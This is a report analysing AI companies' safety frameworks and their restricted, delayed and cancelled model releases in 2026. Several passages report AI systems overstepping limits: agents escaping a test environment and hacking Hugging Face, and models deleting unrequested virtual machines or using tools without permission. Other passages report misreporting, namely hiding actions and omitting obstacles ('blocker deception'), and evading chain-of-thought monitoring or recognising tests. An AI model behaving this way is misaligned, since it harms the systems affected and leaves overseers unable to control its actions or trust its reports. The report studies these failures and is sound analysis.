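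Google DeepMind put a similar condition in the main text of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025. The company wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all relevant developers use them. It recommended these safeguards to the whole industry and said that its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic took almost the same position a year later and received far more criticism, probably because it had promised more.

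Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, published the same month, depends on rivals through its definition of risk, without a separate clause. It defined the most serious level of risk by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already released a model that makes a certain attack possible, an equally capable Meta model no longer enables that attack uniquely, so it may fall below the threshold without any change to the model itself.

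The competitor clause that OpenAI added to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025 lets the company relax its requirements only if it rigorously confirms that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledges the adjustment, judges that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

| Framework | What a rival has to do | What the company may then do |
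|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Bring a global catastrophe close through reckless development | Loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its safeguards and lobby for regulation |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Decline to adopt similar safeguards | Decide not to adopt some of its own |
| Meta, February 2025 | Make the same attack possible first | Rate its own model as less risky |
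| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Reduce its safeguards, on four conditions |

OpenAI's conditions are the most demanding in the table, and the public acknowledgement is especially useful because it would alert everyone else. But OpenAI's safeguards only have to be stronger than the rival's, so the minimum can fall each time a rival releases a model with weaker ones. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 100 and OpenAI's stood at 90, a rival's release of a dangerous model at 40 would let OpenAI drop to 41. If another rival then released one at 20, OpenAI could drop to 21. The condition about overall risk should slow this decline, but it gets easier to meet as overall risk rises, because each further model adds less to a risk that is already high.

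### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a complete rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). The new version separates the measures Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to the industry-wide measures on its own.

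| Subject | Before | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | No training or deployment until safeguards are adequate | No general promise to pause |
| Basic help with chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of weights by states | Required at a later level | Recommended for the industry |
| AI that automates AI research | A written case that the risks are acceptable | Security projects, better records and reports; a strong safety argument is only recommended |
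| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed without explanation |
| Public information | Reports on abilities and safeguards | Regular Risk Reports and a list of goals |

Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic gave up promises about future models but did not weaken any safeguard already in place. They quote Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, as acknowledging that the largest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause alone. Some critics, they report, think Anthropic now makes that promise sound weaker than it was, but Williams and Freund point to the footnote as evidence that it was always conditional.

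Anthropic was close to triggering its rule on AI research when it changed the rule. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to write a case explaining how it had contained the risks. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one, for a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.

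Avoiding paperwork is a poor explanation for why Anthropic appeared to abolish the rule just before it applied. The company had already promised to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, and it published one for Opus 4.6 the same day. Those reports did much of what the written case would have done. The obligation to stop if Anthropic couldn't make the case was more valuable than the written case itself, and the company gave that up too.

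Anthropic explained the rewrite as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the others would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

The rewrite differs from every earlier case. Anthropic changed the rule because it expected to have to choose between pausing and falling behind, and did not expect to pause. No rival's launch had forced that choice. The stated cause was the prospect of competition over several years rather than a sudden shock.

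### Three situations in which rivals matter

Anthropic kept some commitments that depend on competitors. They are in an appendix that describes three situations, two of which concern "highly capable" models. For now, that term means models that pass the threshold for automating AI research.

If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must produce a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment until it can. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

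If competitors have such models, Anthropic's duty depends on how careful those competitors are. When it has strong evidence that all of them can make strong arguments for safety, it must match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and again delay until it can. If even one competitor can't make such an argument, the appendix doesn't require Anthropic to delay.

In the last situation, a competitor adopts a safeguard that is clearly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could do the same at a similar cost. Anthropic must then make a significant effort to catch up, but it does not have to delay anything.

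The duty to be careful while in the lead follows the logic of Armstrong and colleagues' model, but it may rarely apply in practice. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart (reported in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). With rivals that close, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that nobody else will soon have a similar model.

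According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy started with strong safeguards and let the company lower them if rivals were careless, while the new one starts with weaker safeguards and raises them if rivals are careful. With perfect information, the two rules would give much the same result, since Anthropic has strong safeguards under both if every rival is careful, and neither compels it to have them if one is careless.

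The old and new rules differ when Anthropic doesn't know whether its rivals are careful, and it admits in the appendix that it often won't know. If three rivals are all careful, and Anthropic has an independent 70 percent chance of obtaining strong evidence of this for each one, it will have evidence about all three only 34 percent of the time. In the other 66 percent, the new rule doesn't require Anthropic to match them, even though all three are careful. The old rule would have kept the strong safeguards in place in all of these cases, because Anthropic would have had no evidence of carelessness to justify lowering them.

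The starting point matters even more if several companies adopt the same rule. Companies that begin with strong safeguards, and lower them only after seeing a rival do so, can all stay careful indefinitely. But if they all begin with weak safeguards and wait for proof that the others have raised theirs, safeguards can stay weak indefinitely, even though none of the companies wants to be reckless.

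### Testing Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's strongest reason is the collective action problem. Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real, and they doubt that the company would have paused even under the old policy. But the claim that a lone pause would make the world less safe depends on facts that Anthropic didn't supply, such as how long the pause would last, how far behind the company would fall and how much worse its rivals' safeguards are. A company with a popular product may lose little influence from a short pause.

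The argument also leaves out what a pause would communicate. Williams and Freund think a pause by a leading developer would be a credible signal of danger and could prompt the government action that Anthropic says is missing. Reporting that the risk is too high while going ahead anyway would not have the same effect.

Others reject the premise that the world is safer with Anthropic near the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company attracts staff and customers by showing that responsible practices are possible, and rivals then copy it. He tells recruits to let the companies they turned down know which practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He concedes that leading the field makes this work better but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz (2026),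 in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that its best practices are still "woefully inadequate". By his reasoning, the collective action argument leaves out the harm done by staying near the front. He also notes that Amodei accepts a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for refusing to pause for fear of falling behind.

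The evidence supports Anthropic's description of the thresholds as ambiguous. The company had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act together. Instead, its models passed the easy biology tests, which did not prove that they were dangerous. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had come out by the time the trial finished.

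But ambiguity is a poor reason to drop the promise to pause, because in May 2025 it made Anthropic more careful. The company switched on ASL-3 when it couldn't rule the danger out. Williams and Freund describe a better version of the argument. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason to keep finding that the threshold was still a little way off. If a declaration has milder consequences, the company may be more honest about the danger.

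Anthropic also argued that no company could achieve the highest safeguards alone. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, that grades the security of model weights from SL1 to SL5. The report describes SL5, which is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable states, as "currently not possible". That is a good reason not to promise SL5, but it does not explain why Anthropic also moved SL4, a less demanding standard, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

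Anthropic wrote that governments had moved slowly on regulation and that the political climate in the United States favoured growth and competitiveness over safety. This was largely true at the federal level, although California, New York and the European Union had passed laws that drew partly on company frameworks. Williams and Freund replied that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. Amodei's November essay, published nine months after the company gave up its promise, is a partial answer. It outlines a federal law that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI improves itself.

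### Risk Reports, the Roadmap and who checks them

Anthropic offered more information in return for the promises it dropped. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its public models and any internal model that poses significantly greater risks. In these reports, unlike in system cards, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models, explain why the benefits justify it, and disclose if the danger is high in absolute terms. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other developers already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

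Reporting on internal models is an improvement because a model can cause harm inside a company long before customers get it. The older norms mostly concerned release.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals with target dates for security, alignment and safeguards. Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments, but says it will try not to weaken one merely because it can't meet it. By April 2026, the company had met early goals by launching several ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that it completed another goal in October, almost three months early. It had built an automated system to look for ways around its biological weapons classifiers and compared the system's findings with those of the outsiders it pays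 to find such flaws. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the October Roadmap added a goal of completing a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

But Anthropic both chooses the goals and judges whether it has met them. Version 3.0 requires outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund complain that the company is largely evaluating itself. They suggest promises it could keep regardless of what its rivals did, such as a minimum budget for the Roadmap or a board vote before it releases its most capable models.

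The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, publishes an AI Safety Index in which a panel of experts grades AI companies, though only coarsely. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and five other companies got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. The institute organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, so its standards are stricter than many researchers would choose. Still, the panel did not think Anthropic had an adequate plan even before the company's rewrite, when its promise to pause was in place.

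### Four revisions and a threshold

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. In version 3.1, it answered critics by stating that it could still pause in situations outside the appendix. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model now crosses it if it can replace the scarce world-class specialists that a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit.

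Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. It requires the company to disclose when it has removed something from a public Risk Report, but the complete text now has to go to at least 200 staff, rather than nearly all of them. Anthropic also wrote that it "would strongly consider" pausing development or deployment even where the appendix doesn't require it. This is more favorable to pausing than version 3.0, but it isn't a commitment. Version 3.4 also keeps the sentence about a situation that "has not yet arisen."

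Version 3.4 also redefined the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic now considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include automation. Doubling means two years' progress in one, so if computing power and efficiency normally each triple in a year, for a combined gain of 9 times, the doubled rate would be 81 times (9 × 9) in a year. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. The trend must also look likely to speed up further. The threshold isn't met if AI is only keeping progress from slowing down, however much the company depends on it.

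This is more exact than the February wording, but it did not remove the ambiguity that Anthropic had complained about. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, which had access to a private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR calculated from the private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the acceleration had not quite reached two.

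On November 10, Anthropic declared the threshold met in a document for investors before its stock market listing. It based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on any model it already had. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website. He also notes that readers can't check the forecasts behind the decision, because Anthropic withheld them from the public on the grounds that they might help other developers move faster.

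The declaration offers some support for the argument that companies are more honest about reaching a threshold when reaching it requires less of them. Anthropic had a respectable case for waiting for proof, but it declared the threshold on the basis of a forecast. A company seems very unlikely to do that if the declaration would oblige it to stop work. The drawback is that Anthropic does not have to pause and has much lighter obligations instead. It has to pursue unusual security projects, keep central records of all important AI development and use AI to search them for trouble, test its models' alignment systematically, and submit its Risk Reports to outside review.

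Anthropic has reached the appendix's threshold, since it now expects to have a highly capable model, but probably neither of the two duties to delay applies. Its rivals are a few months behind, so it can hardly claim a clear lead. It would also struggle to show that every competitor has catastrophic risk under control, four months after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked another company.

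In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause over inadequate security. But in his November essay, Amodei revealed that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and secure the weights. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. Lotz reports that Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to speed up research on future models.

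### Is an honest condition better than a doubtful promise?

Williams and Freund were at first unhappy with version 3.0 but ended up mildly in favour. They think Anthropic had three options: keep its promise and fall behind if the promise required it, keep the promise in writing but use the footnote to escape it, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last, because a company that relies on an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its contribution to the danger is small even when it isn't.

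A conditional promise to pause leads to more pauses than an unconditional one only if its conditions hold often enough. Suppose Anthropic would have kept an unconditional promise one time in five, and would keep a conditional one nine times in ten when the conditions held. If they hold half the time, the conditional promise produces a pause in 45 percent of cases, compared with 20 percent for the unconditional one. If they hold one time in ten, it produces a pause in only 9 percent. The conditional promise is better when the conditions hold more than about 22 percent of the time. The close race between American developers suggests that the conditions for Anthropic's two duties to delay may hold less often than that.

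The calculation leaves out what happens when a company breaks its word. Anthropic would have faced a scandal, and perhaps an investigation, if it had broken an unconditional promise, and its safety staff could use that prospect as an argument inside the company. Nobody can accuse it of breaking a conditional promise whose conditions were never met. Williams and Freund report that some people also lost confidence in Anthropic over the rewrite, because they had believed the old promise was binding and the company had not corrected them. Anyone who felt misled has less reason to believe the new promises, however realistic they are.

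Stating the condition openly lets rivals respond to it. A competitor that reads Anthropic's appendix knows it can bring about stricter safeguards at Anthropic by proving that its own are strong. This works only if at least one company goes first and outsiders can verify what it did. Williams and Freund worry, however, that other companies will cite the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything like the Risk Reports in exchange.

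## Restricted, delayed and cancelled releases in 2026

Anthropic gave up its general promise to pause, but six weeks later, on April 7, 2026, it released its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations because the model was unusually good at attacking software. Later that year, OpenAI limited the first release of one model, delayed another and cancelled a third, while the leading companies kept launching new models every few weeks.

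| Date in 2026 | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic | Gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners |
| April | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.5 |
| June 9 | Anthropic | Released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners |
| June 24 | OpenAI | Told staff that the government wanted a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| July 9 | OpenAI | Released GPT-5.6 to the public |
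| August 7 | OpenAI | Announced that it was slowing the release of Astra |
| September 1 | Anthropic | Released Fable 5.1, and Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations |
| September 3 | OpenAI | Began releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| September 28 | OpenAI | Confirmed that it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra |
| October 28 | Google | Led a ranking with Gemini 4 Carbon, open to selected users |
| November 17 | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |
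| November 18 | Google | Released Gemini 4 Neon |

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview was a general-purpose model, but it was far better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, at turning a vulnerability (a flaw in software) into an exploit (a working attack). Anthropic tested both models on already-fixed flaws in the Firefox browser. Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview produced them 181 times, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. *Overview*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview's system card, gives a success rate of 72.4 percent on what appears to be the same test.

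Anthropic also reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One in the OpenBSD operating system had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Willison found a recent fix in OpenBSD's public records that matched this description, so outsiders could check at least part of the claim. Critics of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 had no such evidence at first.

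Anthropic called the arrangement Project Glasswing. The partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered $100 million worth of free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Besides giving the developer time to study a risk, as earlier staged releases had, this one gave other companies time to reduce it.

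Willison pointed out that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create excitement about it. He still thought the caution was justified, partly because maintainers of widely used software had independently noticed a change. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on Linux, said the security reports people produced with AI had recently gone from obvious rubbish to real findings.

The notes in *Overview* attribute the restriction on Mythos Preview to the model's hacking abilities and say that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it. This is a good example of a company holding back when no written rule required it to. Anthropic also gave up less by holding back than it did in 2022, when it had no other chatbot to sell. It released Claude Opus 4.7 in April and Opus 4.8 in May, so its customers still got new models.

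### What rivals released in the same nine weeks

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of safety documents. The small blog 4o4-ai.pages.dev reports that OpenAI tested the model and collected feedback from partners before making it widely available. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI did not withhold its newest model from the public.

But GPT-5.5 was probably less dangerous than Mythos Preview. OpenAI rates its models' hacking abilities under its own safety framework, and gave none the top rating, Critical, until September. If those ratings were right, OpenAI did not yet have a model comparable to Mythos Preview, so it neither matched nor undercut Anthropic's restraint.

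Google's position was unusual because, as a Glasswing partner, it could use a competitor's strongest model when the public couldn't. Its own releases are harder to compare because the Free Systems index covers only 28 models. The index includes no Google card between Gemini 3.1 Pro in February and Gemini 3.8 Flash in September, but the version numbers suggest that Google released others in between.

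The nine weeks were therefore a fairly easy test of gated access. In 2022, people on the waitlist for DALL·E 2 could download Stable Diffusion instead. Nobody had publicly released an equivalent of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's restrictions still kept its abilities from most attackers and drove few customers to competitors. But Anthropic warned in April that such abilities would soon spread to less careful developers.

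### Fable 5 and what had changed by June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. They are two configurations of the same model, according to the newsletter Natural 20, which cites the system card. Fable 5 has additional classifiers that block its answers in certain high-risk areas, including biology and cybersecurity. In most of these cases the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. In Anthropic's early data, at least 95 percent of sessions ran entirely on Fable 5.

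Dianne Na Penn, an Anthropic product executive, said the company released the model then because it had more confidence in these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). It said it had red-teamed the classifiers extensively, and Penn acknowledged that they might block some harmless requests at first.

This explanation fits what Anthropic had said in April. It did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but wanted to offer models of that class once it had better safeguards, which it would first try on a less dangerous Opus model. A company is more credible when it states a condition before it acts than when it explains itself afterwards, as OpenAI did when it ended the waitlist for DALL·E 2. But the April passage that Willison quotes gives no error rate or other target for the safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic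 waited until the classifiers were good enough or settled for the ones it had.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to release Fable 5. It had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week earlier, and it charged twice as much for Fable 5 as for the standard version of Opus 4.8. A company preparing to sell shares wants its best product on the market, but it also has more to lose from a disaster, so the filing could have made Anthropic either hastier or more careful.

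A company that sells one model in two configurations loses much less business than one that uses a waitlist, because it restricts only dangerous uses. Fable 5's safeguards changed the answers in no more than about 5 percent of sessions. Keeping most of its market lets the company maintain the restriction under heavier competition. But anyone who gets around the classifiers can use abilities that, nine weeks earlier, Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release.

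### The government's requests

On June 24, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the Trump administration wanted the company to release GPT-5.6 to a short list of trusted partners first. The government would approve access "customer by customer" during this preview. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) reports that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, and describes it as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI released the model to the public fifteen days after Altman's message.

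The administration also asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but later withdrew the request. An executive order provided for voluntary government review of models, so a company can decline if it thinks a review would take too long.

The GPT-5.6 preview resembles the neutral board that Bommasani and colleagues proposed in 2021, because someone other than the developer decided who got early access. It is weak evidence of OpenAI's own willingness to wait. A government can also solve part of the collective action problem, but only if it treats companies alike, because a company loses less by waiting when its rivals have to wait too. If a government request holds back one company's model while a competitor's stays on sale, it has much the same effect as a competitive shock.

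The White House offices were worried about hacking, but GPT-5.6 also had trouble staying within its instructions. Its system card describes a user authorising the model to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers). The model couldn't find them, so it deleted three others without asking. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 despite such findings, but less than three months later it cancelled a model partly because of similar behaviour.

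### The delay of GPT-6 Astra

In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI responded by pausing some of its most advanced training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The pause covered part of the training for its next model, Astra, which had not been involved in the attack. OpenAI used the time to better isolate its training systems and expand monitoring.

On August 7, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had Critical hacking abilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' follow-up, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), suggested this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of such abilities. OpenAI didn't restart one large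 training run for future versions until August 28.

Further tests by experts confirmed the concern. Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system, and combined some of them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file. On September 1, OpenAI rated the model Critical but said its safeguards were now good enough for release. At first, only a small group of testers would get the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

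OpenAI published some of the evidence for its decision. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6. In another, based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and watched whether they attacked surrounding systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 tried to do so in 56 percent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, and Astra never did. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, gives 48 percent for GPT-5.6 on what seems to be a version of this test.)

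But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6. Developers look for signs of bad intentions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information there, and it could sometimes avoid detection when testers told it to. The Stack reported that the UK's AI Security Institute had found the same problem. About a day before OpenAI announced the rollout, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

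The delay is better evidence of restraint under competition than GPT-4's six months of safety work, because this time OpenAI had no large lead. Anthropic had been selling Fable 5 since June. But after the Hugging Face attack, another accident would have damaged OpenAI's reputation much more, and the company's safety framework required stronger safeguards for a Critical model. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so OpenAI would have taken a legal risk by ignoring its own.

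According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, within hours of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI began its own release two days later. Competition may have influenced the exact date, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI made it earlier.

OpenAI kept the first stage of GPT-6 Astra's release very short. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited group of organisations got the model on September 3, and paying customers were to get it "in the coming days". A few days may be enough to notice a serious technical fault, but Solaiman thought it would take weeks or months to study social effects. The separate limit on hacking abilities provided more of the protection that staged release used to provide.

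### GPT-6.1 Astra and its replacement

According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and could have announced it at a developer conference on September 29. On September 28, after The Wall Street Journal broke the story, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the launch.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between a model that gives up too easily, which is annoying to use, and one so persistent that it may do things nobody authorised. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026), Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks or on telling users what it had done. OpenAI said the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra on alignment tests. Gangwar adds that the model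 used outside tools and services without permission and tried to hide the truth about its actions.

This is the clearest case so far of pre-deployment testing stopping a release, because OpenAI discarded a finished upgrade that it could have sold. OpenAI had previously held back GPT-4 until the model was safer and kept an older GPT-4o in reserve, but in both cases it eventually released a version of the new model.

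The timing also suited OpenAI. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI had admitted the previous week that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Cancelling the release made OpenAI look responsible and lost it little, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and OpenAI promised other new models soon. Jain's reasons may still have been true. But a company can more easily follow its test results when it has little to lose, so the decision doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model it badly needed.

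OpenAI released its flagship upgrade, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. This was between two and a half and seven weeks later than an October launch would have been. In the meantime, it released other models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model for everyday work.

The evidence of improvement is mixed. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Poor reporting to users was one of OpenAI's two reasons for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain's statement gave no scores for the cancelled model, so readers can't tell how much better its replacement is. GPT-6.2 Astra may be much better at reporting than GPT-6.1 Astra and still be slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra.

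OpenAI did start documenting this problem more closely. The GPT-6 Astra card had no section on what OpenAI calls "blocker deception", but *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update OpenAI published nine days after the cancellation, has one, as does OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

Similar test scores may also be less reassuring than they look. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. Astra was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Mowshowitz argues that OpenAI is losing ground if its scores stay the same while models become more capable and better at spotting tests. OpenAI also found that resistance to jailbreaks had worsened, and to compensate, it adjusted what both GPT-6.2 models refuse.

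GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Even so, most paying users and developers got it on the first day (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). The wait for general access had fallen from up to two weeks for GPT-5.6 to a few days for GPT-6 Astra and none for GPT-6.2. An upgrade to a model already on sale may need less time, and OpenAI tightened its hacking safeguards even though that might hinder some legitimate security work (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates*, 2026). But the launch was plainly competitive. OpenAI cut its flagship's prices by 20 percent and advertised a higher score than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5 percent of the cost (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower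 Cost*, 2026).

### Google's four models in seven weeks

The next day, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it third overall, behind Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Google had been more restrictive with an earlier model. On October 28, Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the same ranking, nine points above its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, but Google gave only selected users access. In 2025, by contrast, Google had labelled Gemini 2.5 Pro experimental and given it to all its free users within days. A company that limits access to the top-ranked model gives up some sales and attention, but Carbon's limited release is still weak evidence of caution, because Google could also have been short of computing power or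 wanted large customers to try the model first.

A rapid series of launches leaves Google less time to learn from how people use one model before releasing the next. That learning was OpenAI's original argument for iterative deployment. The pace does not prove that Google tested less, since Google can test several models at once.

### Longer safety documents, published on time

The most important safety documents of 2026 were long and published on time. Anthropic published the system card for Mythos Preview on the day it announced the model. The card has 244 pages, about twice as many as the Claude Opus 4 card a year earlier, and was Anthropic's first for a model it wasn't selling commercially, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is dated the day the model was released and runs to more than 70 pages, or 28,000 words by Free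 Systems' count. By contrast, the cards for GPT-4o in 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 came out weeks after the models.

These documents report results unfavorable to their publishers, which is better evidence of quality than their length. The GPT-6 Astra card describes the decline in monitorability in detail and includes outside evaluations by the UK institute and Apollo Research.

OpenAI documented some smaller models in supplements instead of full system cards. It added GPT-6 Sol and Luna to the Astra card as an appendix on September 22, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. Supplements are better than publishing nothing, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1, and they suit a company that releases closely related models every few weeks. However, readers have to piece the evidence together from several documents.

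The practice has also spread. Free Systems lists cards from nine developers, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and xAI, which released Grok 4 without one in 2025. The index can't show how many other models came out without a card.

### What the law now requires

Part of this documentation is now a legal duty rather than a voluntary norm.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Maximum fine |
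|---|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report by the time a new frontier model is released | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish safety protocols; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Since August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks from the most powerful models; keep technical documents for regulators | 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

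Senate Bill 53 is the law that matters most for system cards. It requires large developers to report a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The duty begins when a developer makes a model available for others to use, so it probably covered Mythos Preview even though only Anthropic's partners had access. The European law does not require a public system card, and more of the documentation stays between developers and regulators.

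The California law requires summaries, so a short report could comply. It didn't require Anthropic to publish 244 pages or OpenAI to publish everything it found about Astra's monitorability. This extra detail is now the voluntary part of the documentation norm, and a company under pressure could cut it without missing a legal deadline.

The three laws affect staged release and testing much less. None sets a minimum waiting period between a limited release and a general one, or bars a company from releasing a model that scored worse than its predecessor. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and OpenAI's to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra are therefore better evidence of voluntary restraint than any document published in 2026.

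### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

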